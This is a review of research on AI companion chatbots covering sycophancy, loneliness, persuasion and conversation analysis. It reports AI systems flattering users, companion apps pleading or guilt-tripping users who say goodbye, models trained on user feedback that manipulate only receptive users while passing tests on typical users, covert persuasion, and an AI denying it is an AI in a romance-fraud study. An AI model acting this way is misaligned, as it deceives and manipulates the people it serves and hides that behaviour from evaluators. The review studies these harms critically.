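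The three-week trial tested whether such effects last. Participants chose from topics in which someone had done, or was considering, something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o supported participants, and the challenging version questioned their reasoning. For the neutral version, a second step removed any approving language from the chatbot's replies. Including a neutral version avoids the main weakness of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which compared approval with disapproval.

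By the end of the trial, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who had used the neutral one (d = 0.20). They spent about as much time with other people (d = −0.03). They also came 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice, though on average they still preferred people.

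Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction fell because the chatbot raised the standard for feeling understood. Participants in the neutral group rated other people 0.56 points higher than the chatbot on how understood they made them feel. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. That calculation can't prove the explanation, because the trial randomised which chatbot participants used but not how understood they felt.

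Another explanation is that a chatbot that always takes the user's side makes their friends and family look worse. The researchers tested this in another study, in which 1,099 people discussed a conflict with a chatbot once. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This casts some doubt on how much flattery alone contributed to the larger effects that Cheng and colleagues found, although Cheng's team measured how right people felt rather than how much they blamed the other person.

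The change in satisfaction was small, a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, which the researchers had planned to measure but not as a main test. But the change appeared after only twelve conversations, in people who were not especially vulnerable. Effects on the main outcomes were not significantly larger in people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice, though such comparisons need bigger samples than the trial itself. If the dissatisfaction lasted for a year, some users might start to see their friends less, but a three-week trial could not detect this.

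### Self-image after twelve conversations

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the most direct test so far of whether weeks of flattery inflate people's self-image. Participants compared themselves with the average person and with people they knew, before and after the three weeks. The sycophantic chatbot did not significantly raise their ratings relative to the average person (d = 0.06, p = 0.26). The effect was slightly larger relative to people they knew, but could be due to chance (d = 0.11, p = 0.08). Participants were also no less willing to accept that they might be wrong.

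Given these p-values, the true effect is probably between about −0.05 and 0.17 standard deviations for the average person, and between about −0.01 and 0.23 for people they knew. A small effect remains possible, but this is strong evidence that the effects of the conversations don't simply add up. If each of the twelve conversations had added just 0.03 standard deviations and these effects hadn't faded, the total would have been 0.36.

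Rathje and colleagues, however, found that people were more inclined to rate themselves as better than average after one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot. The simplest explanation is that the boost fades within hours or days, so even twelve conversations produce no lasting rise. There is little sign that participants instead learned to ignore the flattery, since they continued to feel more understood by the sycophantic chatbot and to find it more helpful.

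The subject of the conversations may matter too. Agreement about politics may make people feel intelligent, but being told that it's fine to skip sleep may also remind them that they have been skipping it. The comparison with a neutral chatbot would miss any boost people get from talking through their problems with any chatbot. Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking the same people to rate themselves immediately after the first conversation, immediately after the last and again a week later.

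A measure of how favourably people rate themselves also misses other changes in self-image. A woman might come to see herself as fragile, or as someone her family has never understood, without rating herself any higher than before. The trial did not test for self-concept alignment, a shift in users' self-image towards the chatbot's traits, which Li and colleagues reported after a single conversation.

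The other trials add little on this point. Guingrich and Graziano measured self-esteem in all four of their surveys and used it to identify vulnerable participants, but did not report whether it changed more with Replika than with word games. Kirk and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of overlapping circles to show how close they felt to the chatbot, but this does not measure what people believe about themselves.

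### Following the chatbot's advice

In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot had stronger intentions to act on its advice than people who talked to the neutral one. Those intentions did not grow over the three weeks, though they should have if weeks of use made people easier to influence. A sycophantic chatbot may therefore have about as much influence in the first session as in the twelfth. The sycophantic chatbot's advice was also more self-focused and less considerate of others.

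Kirk and colleagues found some growth in reliance, but only when they compared topics. Their measure of reliance combined wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and having used its information or advice. People who discussed emotional topics scored 7 points higher on it than people who debated policy in the first week, and 10 points higher in the fourth. A higher score need not mean weaker judgment, because someone who spends a month discussing their marriage gets more usable advice than someone who debates rail fares.

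Both measures rely on self-reports. Kirk and colleagues also had participants do weekly tasks in which they discussed with the chatbot either moral dilemmas or whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. Repeating the tasks could show whether the same chatbot becomes more persuasive as people get to know it, but the researchers left the results for a separate paper.

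## Experiments on persuasion and manipulation by chatbots

Researchers have good evidence on whether companions manipulate people and whether the manipulation works, but very little on whether attachment makes it work better. These are separate questions because people can be attached to a companion that never tries to steer them, and a complete stranger can be skilled at manipulating them.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

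People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, as they would to a person. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found goodbyes in about 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chatbot records, and more often in longer conversations. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, which gives the app a chance to change their mind.

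The researchers tested how six widely used companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app, and two of them checked the replies for emotional manipulation. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness companion from a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies were manipulative. With Flourish included, the average is 31%.

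Of the manipulative replies, 34% suggested that the user was leaving too soon, 21% implied that leaving would hurt the companion, 20% pressed the user to answer a question, and 16% hinted at something the user would miss. In 13%, the companion described holding the user back or otherwise refused to let them go. In 3%, it carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

These replies vary a lot in seriousness. The most common type was also the mildest, such as "You're leaving already?", which a friendly host might say. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, so the rates for these apps partly depend on which characters were popular. The audit also can't show whether any company wanted its companion to plead with users. A language model could have learned to do this from romantic fiction. But Flourish's result suggests that companies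 can avoid such replies.

### How long the appeals keep people talking

De Freitas and his co-authors then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 Americans chat for 15 minutes with a companion based on GPT-4 and then send a farewell. The companion answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, set in an imaginary app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

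| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Messages sent | Intent to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
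| Says it needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages. The largest increase in time was about sixfold, or 82 seconds. If that happened every night without the effect wearing off, it would add up to roughly eight hours a year.

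Participants' own ratings suggest that they stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Guilt did not explain any of the increase, perhaps because participants had met the companion only 15 minutes earlier. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. In 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One participant assured the pleading companion that it had been "more than enough".

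The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of manipulation. The neutral reply wished the user a peaceful day and ended the conversation, while the most effective reply practically prompted the user to ask "What is it?" None of the replies included a harmless question, such as whether the user had plans for the evening. Some people might have stayed to answer that too.

### What the appeals cost the company

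Manipulation can also drive users away. Compared with people who read the neutral reply, those who read the begging or arm-grabbing replies were much more inclined to stop using the app and warn others about it. They were also more likely to think someone should sue the company, with average ratings of 31 and 37 out of 100, compared with 17 for the neutral reply.

The hint that the companion had one more thing to say did the company no measurable harm on any of these questions, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. It also kept people in the conversation longest. A company that tested many replies, kept the ones that prolonged conversations and dropped the ones that put people off would probably end up with something similar. However, these ratings came from people reading about an app they had never used. Someone who has talked to the same companion for a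 year might forgive a plea that strikes an outsider as creepy, or might be more hurt by it.

### How manipulation can arise without intent

Training on people's approval can produce unintended manipulation as well as sycophancy. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, only some of whom rewarded manipulation. The models learned to manipulate those users while behaving properly with the rest, even when only 2% of users rewarded manipulation.

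If a commercial companion learned to target receptive users this way, its maker could easily miss it, because the chatbot's behavior would look fine in a test on typical users. The experiment shows that such targeting is possible, but not that any company's chatbot does it. The researchers built the receptive users into the simulation, and real people react less consistently.

A chatbot may also manipulate people simply because it has a goal. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested two versions of the company's Gemini 3 Pro, both with the hidden goal of changing people's views. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics, while they told the other not to deceive anyone or make things up and didn't mention such tactics. Another language model checked the replies from conversations about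 public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false promises. It found at least one in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Some of the flagged replies may have been fair arguments, since warning that a policy could lead to deaths isn't necessarily manipulative.

The study involved 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with one of two versions of a chatbot, one of which had manipulative instructions, or read cards that also favoured one side. On public policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but the manipulative version did no better than the other. In some of the other tests, it was better at strengthening people's existing preference between two investment funds and at reversing their preference between two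 supplements.

Manipulation therefore sometimes adds to the effect of ordinary argument, but the number of manipulative replies is a poor guide to a chatbot's influence. In the farewell audit, PolyBuzz produced about four times as many manipulative replies as Chai, but this does not mean that it keeps people in a conversation four times as long. Results from one country may not apply in another, since responses in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons.

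### How well chatbots persuade strangers

Chatbots can be very persuasive without having any relationship with the user. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had spent about eight paid hours researching the issues and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

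People's agreement with a policy was 8.3 points higher on a 100-point scale after a conversation with a debater than after one on an unrelated topic, and about 13 points higher after a conversation with an AI. None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence.

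The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers made its messages as short and slow as the debaters' own, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people were poor at telling which persuaders had made things up.

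This is mostly persuasion by argument, even if some of the facts were wrong, and it makes a close relationship seem less important. A companion could change its user's mind about a tax more effectively with a long list of facts than with affection. But Hackenburg and colleagues studied strangers, and they point out that a message from someone we know can be unusually effective.

Most of the effect also faded. When the researchers questioned people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A companion could repeat its argument before the effect wore off, but the experiment did not test whether repetition would sustain the effect.

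### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested repeated influence by a familiar chatbot. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and paid American voters to use it for everyday tasks such as planning trips and looking things up. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. In one group, the assistant began to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did this at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted in naturally. The other two groups continued with an ordinary assistant, and at the end of the eight weeks one of them also had one conversation with a separate chatbot that argued openly against their view.

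The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would equal about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, though the 0.034 effect on the full opinion scale was just statistically significant.

The covert argument had little effect partly because people rarely encountered it. The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, although the researchers had added an economics story and suggested topics to the app to create more openings. Even people who encountered the argument moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert version was also much shorter, with a median of 54 words naming the policy per conversation,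 compared with 212 in the open one, and a remark about basic income is easy to skim past when it appears in the middle of a household budget.

Repeating the argument did not clearly make it more persuasive. Weekly surveys showed no increase in the effect over time, and people whose conversations offered more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often but were no more persuaded. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect was about 0.10 standard deviations. This could mean that each mention had a brief effect that then faded, as the effects did over a longer period in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. But people with a recent opening may also have differed from the others in other ways.

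Compared with people who had the ordinary assistant, the other users were slightly more likely to say that their assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. But they sent about as many messages and trusted their assistant just as much.

These results are reassuring about secret political campaigns, at least on assistants that people use mainly for other things, but less so about personal influence by a companion. Few people bring up basic income, whereas someone who talks to a companion about her marriage every evening gives it a chance to influence her each time. It could keep suggesting that her husband didn't appreciate her without changing the subject, and she would have little reason to suspect a campaign. It also wouldn't be limited to one or two sentences on the topic.

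### Trust-building in romance fraud

Fraudsters who pose as romantic partners spend weeks gaining a victim's trust before they ask for money. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these scams. In one operation, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust by text message, and language models can do much of this.

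In a week-long experiment, 22 volunteers exchanged messages every day with two partners they had not met, a human and an AI that denied being an AI. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers did so for the AI and four for the human. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

Those percentages come from very few people, and another ten volunteers had dropped out. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partner a puzzle game, so some people may have preferred one of the apps. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced fraudsters. Installing a free app is also much less risky than sending a stranger your savings.

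The bigger limitation for understanding companions is that the partners asked the volunteers to install the app only at the end of the week. We don't know how many would have agreed on the first day, so we can't tell whether a week of friendly conversation made them more willing. The experiment shows only that the AI was better than the humans at getting people to agree. Companion users also usually know they are talking to an AI, whereas the volunteers believed both partners were human.

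Even a brief chat beforehand may help a persuader. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025), participants talked with one AI that tried to persuade them and a second that appeared to be another target of the persuasion. Participants' attitudes changed most when the second AI gave in and the conversation had started with an icebreaker. They changed less when the second AI held out, much as a single dissenter reduced conformity in Asch's experiments. An app with several characters in one group chat could produce either effect, even though one company controls them all.

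### Whether loneliness, attachment or long use makes people easier to influence

Writers on AI sometimes treat the link between loneliness and being easier to persuade as established. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper, says that lonely and vulnerable people with poor social networks are at the highest risk of manipulation. That may be true even if lonely people aren't easier to persuade, because loneliness could increase their risk in other ways.

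De Freitas proposes in his paper on attachment that people want comfort from those they are attached to, but also want to look after anyone close to them who seems distressed. A companion that pleads with a user not to go may appeal to both desires, so he predicts that such pleas will work better on more attached users. He suggests testing this by first increasing people's attachment, for example through repeated conversations. He also suspects that older people who have lost family or pets may be particularly susceptible, because they have fewer others to care for.

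Few experiments have directly tested whether attachment to a chatbot makes people easier to manipulate, and the closest ones found little effect. In a third farewell experiment with 1,160 people, De Freitas and his co-authors compared 5 minutes of conversation before the goodbye with 15. The longer conversation made no difference to how long people stayed after saying goodbye. But ten extra minutes is very little time to grow attached, and the experiment tested only one tactic, in which the companion hinted that it had one more thing to say. That hint relies on curiosity, which a stranger can arouse just as easily. Testing a guilt appeal on people who had used the companion for months would be more informative.

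Velez and colleagues asked people how much they trusted the assistant before it began its covert campaign. Its arguments moved people who trusted it by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The p-value implies that the true difference probably lies between about −0.05 and 0.13, so trust might have no effect or might matter more than estimated. Trusting people may also be easier to persuade in general. Average trust had risen slightly over the first four weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5, but the researchers didn't test whether this increase made people easier to persuade. Because the open conversation was with a separate chatbot, the experiment also doesn't show whether a familiar assistant would have argued more effectively.

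The best sign that a chatbot's influence might grow comes from a shorter study. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. Between the first and last sessions, participants' feeling of closeness to the chatbot rose by about 0.8 standard deviations, and their stated willingness to follow its advice rose by about 0.3. These figures are larger than the usual effect sizes would be, because the researchers excluded stable differences between people when calculating the standard deviations.

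By contrast, participants' intentions to follow advice did not grow in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. Even when such intentions do grow, this indicates greater susceptibility only if people also become more willing to take bad advice.

The five-day study tested whether participants would accept bad advice. In the last session, the chatbot suggested new uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants chose which to accept, believing that part of their pay depended on choosing plausible ones. Participants whose chatbot had been drawing on summaries of their earlier conversations accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than those whose chatbot remembered nothing. This is evidence that being remembered for a few days does not make people noticeably more gullible. But everyone had used the chatbot for five days by then, so the test could not show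 whether using it had any effect. Giving the same task to people who had never used the chatbot would have helped answer that.

Trust may be correlated with persuasion without being the reason a warm chatbot persuades. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, 2026), 407 people made decisions in a fictional scenario while an AI assistant argued against an expert's recommendation. People who trusted the assistant more were more likely to be persuaded and to rely on it. But making the assistant warmer, or tailoring what it said to the user, did not increase persuasion by increasing trust. The study covered a single encounter, and warmth may take longer to build trust.

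None of the three larger experiments recruited people because they were lonely or already attached to a companion. The experiments also did not try the same misleading argument on both newcomers and people randomly assigned to months of companion use, which would be the most direct test of whether that use makes people easier to manipulate.

Heavy users may be at greater risk even if such a test finds no difference, because they encounter more appeals. In the covert campaign, four in ten people never heard the argument. A lonely user who talks to a companion for two hours every night will hear far more of what it says, and say goodbye to it far more often, than someone who opens the app once a week. That user could be as resistant to each appeal as anyone else and still give in more times over a year.

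## Surveys that follow companion users over time

Hardly any of the experiments recruited people because they already had an AI companion. Surveys can reach these users and follow them for a year instead of a month. But because the users chose to start, whatever led them to a companion, such as a bereavement or a long illness, may also explain how they feel later.

The surveys mostly cover loneliness, attachment and time spent with other people. These matter for manipulation because someone who sees their friends less also hears fewer doubts about what a chatbot tells them. But the surveys contain very little evidence about self-image and no tests of whether users had become easier to persuade.

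### Does loneliness or chatbot use come first?

Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or both. To separate these possibilities, Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. According to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026), participants reported how emotionally isolated they had felt in the previous four months, and how often they had used chatbots socially, such as for company or for advice on life decisions. In each survey, 26% to 30% of participants had used chatbots socially.

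The usual way to analyse such data is a cross-lagged model, which consists of two equations. With surveys in January and May, they are

isolation in May = *a* × isolation in January + *b* × chatbot use in January + everything else

chatbot use in May = *c* × chatbot use in January + *d* × isolation in January + everything else

Chatbot use predicts later isolation, and *b* is positive, if chatbot users tend to be more isolated by May than non-users who were equally isolated in January. *d* is positive if, among people who used chatbots equally often in January, those who were more isolated tend to use them more by May. Both *b* and *d* can be positive at once.

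Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people whose use had increased tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. With a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore stronger than the evidence for the reverse.

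In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that chatbots affect passing feelings of isolation more than people's stable view of themselves. "We wouldn't necessarily expect it to reshape our whole self-image," she says. That is plausible, but the result is about how connected people feel, not what they believe about their own traits or worth.

Another explanation is that the survey measured isolation with a single question, which is noisy. A man who has felt isolated for months might answer the January survey on an unusually good day. By May, his isolation score would have risen back to its usual level. If he had been using a chatbot because he was lonely, this rise would look like an effect of the chatbot. The link disappeared with the broader measure, which is less prone to this error.

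A cross-lagged model also can't rule out a change that affects both loneliness and chatbot use. Some versions compare each person with their own average, which removes the influence of lasting traits such as shyness, but not of depression that develops during the year. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as breakups, moves and new babies. These events did not lead to more chatbot use, so they probably don't explain the result. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

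### Who uses Character.AI for company

Folk and Dunn studied the general population, in which most people did not use chatbots socially. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Of these, 237 also donated records of 4,664 chat sessions. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026.

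Companionship was the main reason for using chatbots for 11.8% of respondents, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". Among those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. Asking people their main reason for using a chatbot may therefore miss many who sometimes treat it as a companion.

People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were slightly more likely to choose companionship as their main reason, by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation of network size. About 60% of the whole sample were in a relationship, and single people were slightly less likely than others to name companionship, so the users who named it were not mainly single people looking for a partner.

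Users who named companionship reported wellbeing 0.48 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who used chatbots equally intensively for other reasons. This is about as large as the difference between single people and people in relationships. When the researchers adjusted for the size of users' social networks instead of intensity of use, the difference was 0.22 points and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Part of the larger figure may therefore reflect that companionship users had fewer people to talk to in the first place.

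Zhang and colleagues report that the link between companionship use and low wellbeing was stronger among intensive users. Their figures suggest that this was because heavy users with other main reasons for use were doing better than light ones, not because heavy companionship users were doing worse. Wellbeing was 0.30 points higher for each standard deviation of intensity among people with other main reasons, but almost unrelated to intensity (−0.01) among companionship users.

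The pattern was clearer for confiding in the chatbot. Among companionship users, wellbeing was about 0.30 points lower for each standard deviation increase in willingness to share personal information. Sharing more might do harm, but people in distress also have more to share. Of the most revealing conversations, 61% dealt with emotional distress and 18% with suicidal thoughts. Neither pattern was significant when the researchers identified companionship users by how they described the chatbot instead of by their main reason for using it.

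Among people with few confidants, companionship use did not make up for the lack of them, nor was it linked to a larger drop in wellbeing, though the estimate was imprecise. People with more confidants had higher wellbeing, but this link was weaker among those whose overall chatbot use was heavy. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that chatbots may weaken the benefits of friendship, but the same figures also mean that the link between heavy use and wellbeing was most positive among people with few confidants.

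All of these comparisons were made at a single point in time, so the survey could not test the causal direction suggested by the headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

### Does time with other people explain the difference?

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 answered the second, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbots as companions rose from 173 to 217. People who used chatbots intensively at first also used them more for companionship later, even after adjusting for their original reason for using them. This fits the idea that attachment grows with use, although people who disliked having a companion may have left.

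Use in the first survey did not directly predict wellbeing a year later, once the researchers controlled for earlier wellbeing and use at that later point. More intense use at that later point weakly predicted lower wellbeing, by about 0.08 standard deviations for each standard deviation of use.

The researchers proposed that chatbots reduce wellbeing by displacing time with other people. To estimate how much of the link this could explain, they multiplied two associations:

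(use and time with people) × (time with people and wellbeing) = −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

According to the paper's abstract, lower in-person contact mainly explains the lower wellbeing. But in-person contact accounts for −0.02 of the total −0.08, which is less than a third. The remaining −0.06 was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07), but that doesn't mean it was zero. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots, time with others accounted for only about a sixth of the link with lower wellbeing.

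The timing of the questions is a bigger problem. The researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether anyone was seeing less of other people than before. They also measured current use, contact and wellbeing at the same time. Someone whose illness keeps her at home may see fewer friends, feel worse and spend more time on Character.AI, even if the chatbot hasn't taken the place of any of her friends.

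The researchers tried to address the timing by simulating how much people might have used chatbots between the two surveys. The link between chatbot use and wellbeing stayed negative, but it weakened as the simulated use came closer to what people had reported in the first survey. A short-lived effect of chatbots could explain this, but so could people's current circumstances affecting both their chatbot use and their wellbeing.

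Heavy users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return for the second survey. The researchers corrected for these losses statistically, but the correction can't show what happened to the missing users. The study could understate the harm if the users most absorbed in their companions dropped out, or overstate it if the missing users were mostly heavy users who were doing well.

### What Replika users wrote before and after

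Researchers can use old social media posts to see what people were like before they had a companion. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified Reddit users who had written about "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after each person first posted in a Replika forum. They compared 1,984 of these people with 5,657 users of forums about the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant, and with 6,770 people who had posted in general forums about films or cute animals.

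The researchers first estimated how likely each person was to be a Replika user, based on their earlier posting habits, vocabulary and signs of loneliness or mental illness. They grouped people with similar estimates, then calculated

extra change = (Replika users after − before) − (comparison users after − before)

This approach, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the groups and any change that affects both equally, such as a rise in loneliness over the winter.

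Replika users' posts showed more signs of loneliness (d = 0.19) and suicidal thoughts (d = 0.12) relative to the voice-assistant users. The differences from the general users were similar (0.14 for loneliness and 0.19 for suicidal thoughts). Yuan and colleagues also report the loneliness results as increases of 106% and 63% for the two comparisons, which makes the differences seem much larger than the effect sizes do. Signs of anxiety fell relative to the voice-assistant users.

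The "increase" in loneliness is less alarming than it sounds, because Replika users' average use of lonely language hardly changed while it declined in both comparison groups. Replika may have kept people from recovering, but matching can also produce this pattern. To find film fans who resembled Replika users, the researchers had to favour those who had written about loneliness more than film fans usually do. Some of these fans were probably having a bad year and would have returned to normal anyway.

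Someone who joins a Replika forum has a new place to discuss loneliness, so they may mention it more often without feeling lonelier. People may also have started using Replika long before their first post. The study shows that Replika users wrote differently from similar people over time, but it is weak evidence that Replika caused the difference.

### How users take to a new chatbot

People's experience with one companion seems to affect how they see the next. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 110 Replika and Character.AI users to talk once a week for four weeks to a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot had no name or character of its own, but it could draw on earlier sessions. Participants rated it on 22 measures, such as how attached they felt to it, and the researchers compared these scores with participants' ratings of their own companions.

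People who rated their own companion highly also tended to rate the new chatbot highly. In the second week, the new chatbot fell further behind people's own companions on 16 of the 22 measures, but it began to catch up from the third week. Hwang and colleagues conclude that within a month, people can develop a relationship with a new chatbot like the one they have with their own companion.

By their figures, the gaps narrowed less than this suggests. The gap in attachment was 0.30 points on a seven-point scale in the first week, 0.79 in the second and 0.24 in the fourth. The gap in engagement was 0.28 in both the first week and the last. Most of the narrowing therefore only reversed the second week's widening. By the end, nine of the 22 measures still differed significantly, including how irreplaceable the chatbot felt. Only 84 people took part in the final week, and if those who disliked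 the chatbot left, that alone would have narrowed the gaps.

The similarity in the first week may be more important, because people can't have grown attached to a chatbot they had just met and so probably brought much of that feeling with them. If so, a user who deletes one companion might soon feel much the same about another, and differences in attachment between users may not be effects of the chatbot they use. These results concern how people see the chatbot, and don't show that their view of themselves came to resemble it.

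### Why the surveys and trials differ

In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, a sycophantic chatbot made people less satisfied with their social contact but did not reduce the time they spent with others. Folk and Dunn's results are broadly similar, since chatbot use predicted feelings of isolation but not a loss of connection on the broader measure. The follow-up of Character.AI users seems to conflict with the trial, because heavier users spent less time with people.

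One possible reason is that displacement takes longer than three weeks. About half of the Character.AI users had been on the platform for over a year when they joined the study, and they probably averaged around half an hour a day. Someone who feels slightly less satisfied after seeing friends might keep all her plans this month but accept fewer invitations over a year. The effect could also be too small for some trials to detect. For example, a difference of 0.08 standard deviations would have been far too small for the Replika trial by Guingrich and Graziano to detect.

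The other possible reason is that people with less company choose to use chatbots more. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, while the version they were randomly assigned made no significant difference. We would expect this result if the circumstances that lead to heavy use caused much of the harm.

Dunn's group ran a trial with students in which a supportive chatbot reduced loneliness no more than keeping a journal did. But according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the chatbot seemed to ease negative moods, and the study does not show that chatbots make people lonelier. The surveys' negative results may therefore partly reflect what lonely users lack rather than what chatbots do to them.

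The experiment by Zhao and colleagues is still the best evidence for displacement. It randomly assigned some people to give up ChatGPT, so earlier loneliness can't easily explain the result. But few of them used ChatGPT mainly for company, and someone whose only confidant is a chatbot might not find a person to replace it.

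## What records of real conversations show

Records of conversations contain what the user and the chatbot wrote, while surveys depend on what people notice about their own use of a companion and are willing to report. The companies that run the chatbots hold the largest collections of these records, and they mostly study them with software so that nobody has to read private messages.

### How to study conversations that nobody reads

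Researchers usually analyze these records with classifiers, which here are language models instructed to answer one question about a piece of text, such as whether the chatbot calls the user by a pet name. They can run a classifier on millions of conversations and look only at the totals. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used 25 classifiers. Five check for broad themes such as loneliness or dependence. The other 20 check for specific signs, and run only if a related theme is found.

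Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, uses a model to describe each conversation. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group. Researchers see the summaries and the number of conversations in each group. Anthropic (2026) warns that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the originals. For example, a question about "relying on Claude" might put a programmer who uses it all day in the same category as a man who asks it whether he may eat lunch.

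Other researchers read conversations that users donate, but the donors are rarely typical. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) uses chats from an earlier survey of 303 Replika and Character.AI users. Of these, 167 agreed to share their conversations, and 130 sent usable transcripts. People with the most embarrassing or painful conversations may well have been among those who refused. Character.AI users with such conversations may also have declined to donate chats to Zhang and colleagues.

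### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

The largest study of possible harm is by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a team mainly from Anthropic and the University of Toronto. They analysed about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In their terms, a conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, or leads them to judgments or actions that don't fit their own values. A transcript seldom reveals whether this happened, so the researchers rated each conversation's potential for three kinds of distortion:

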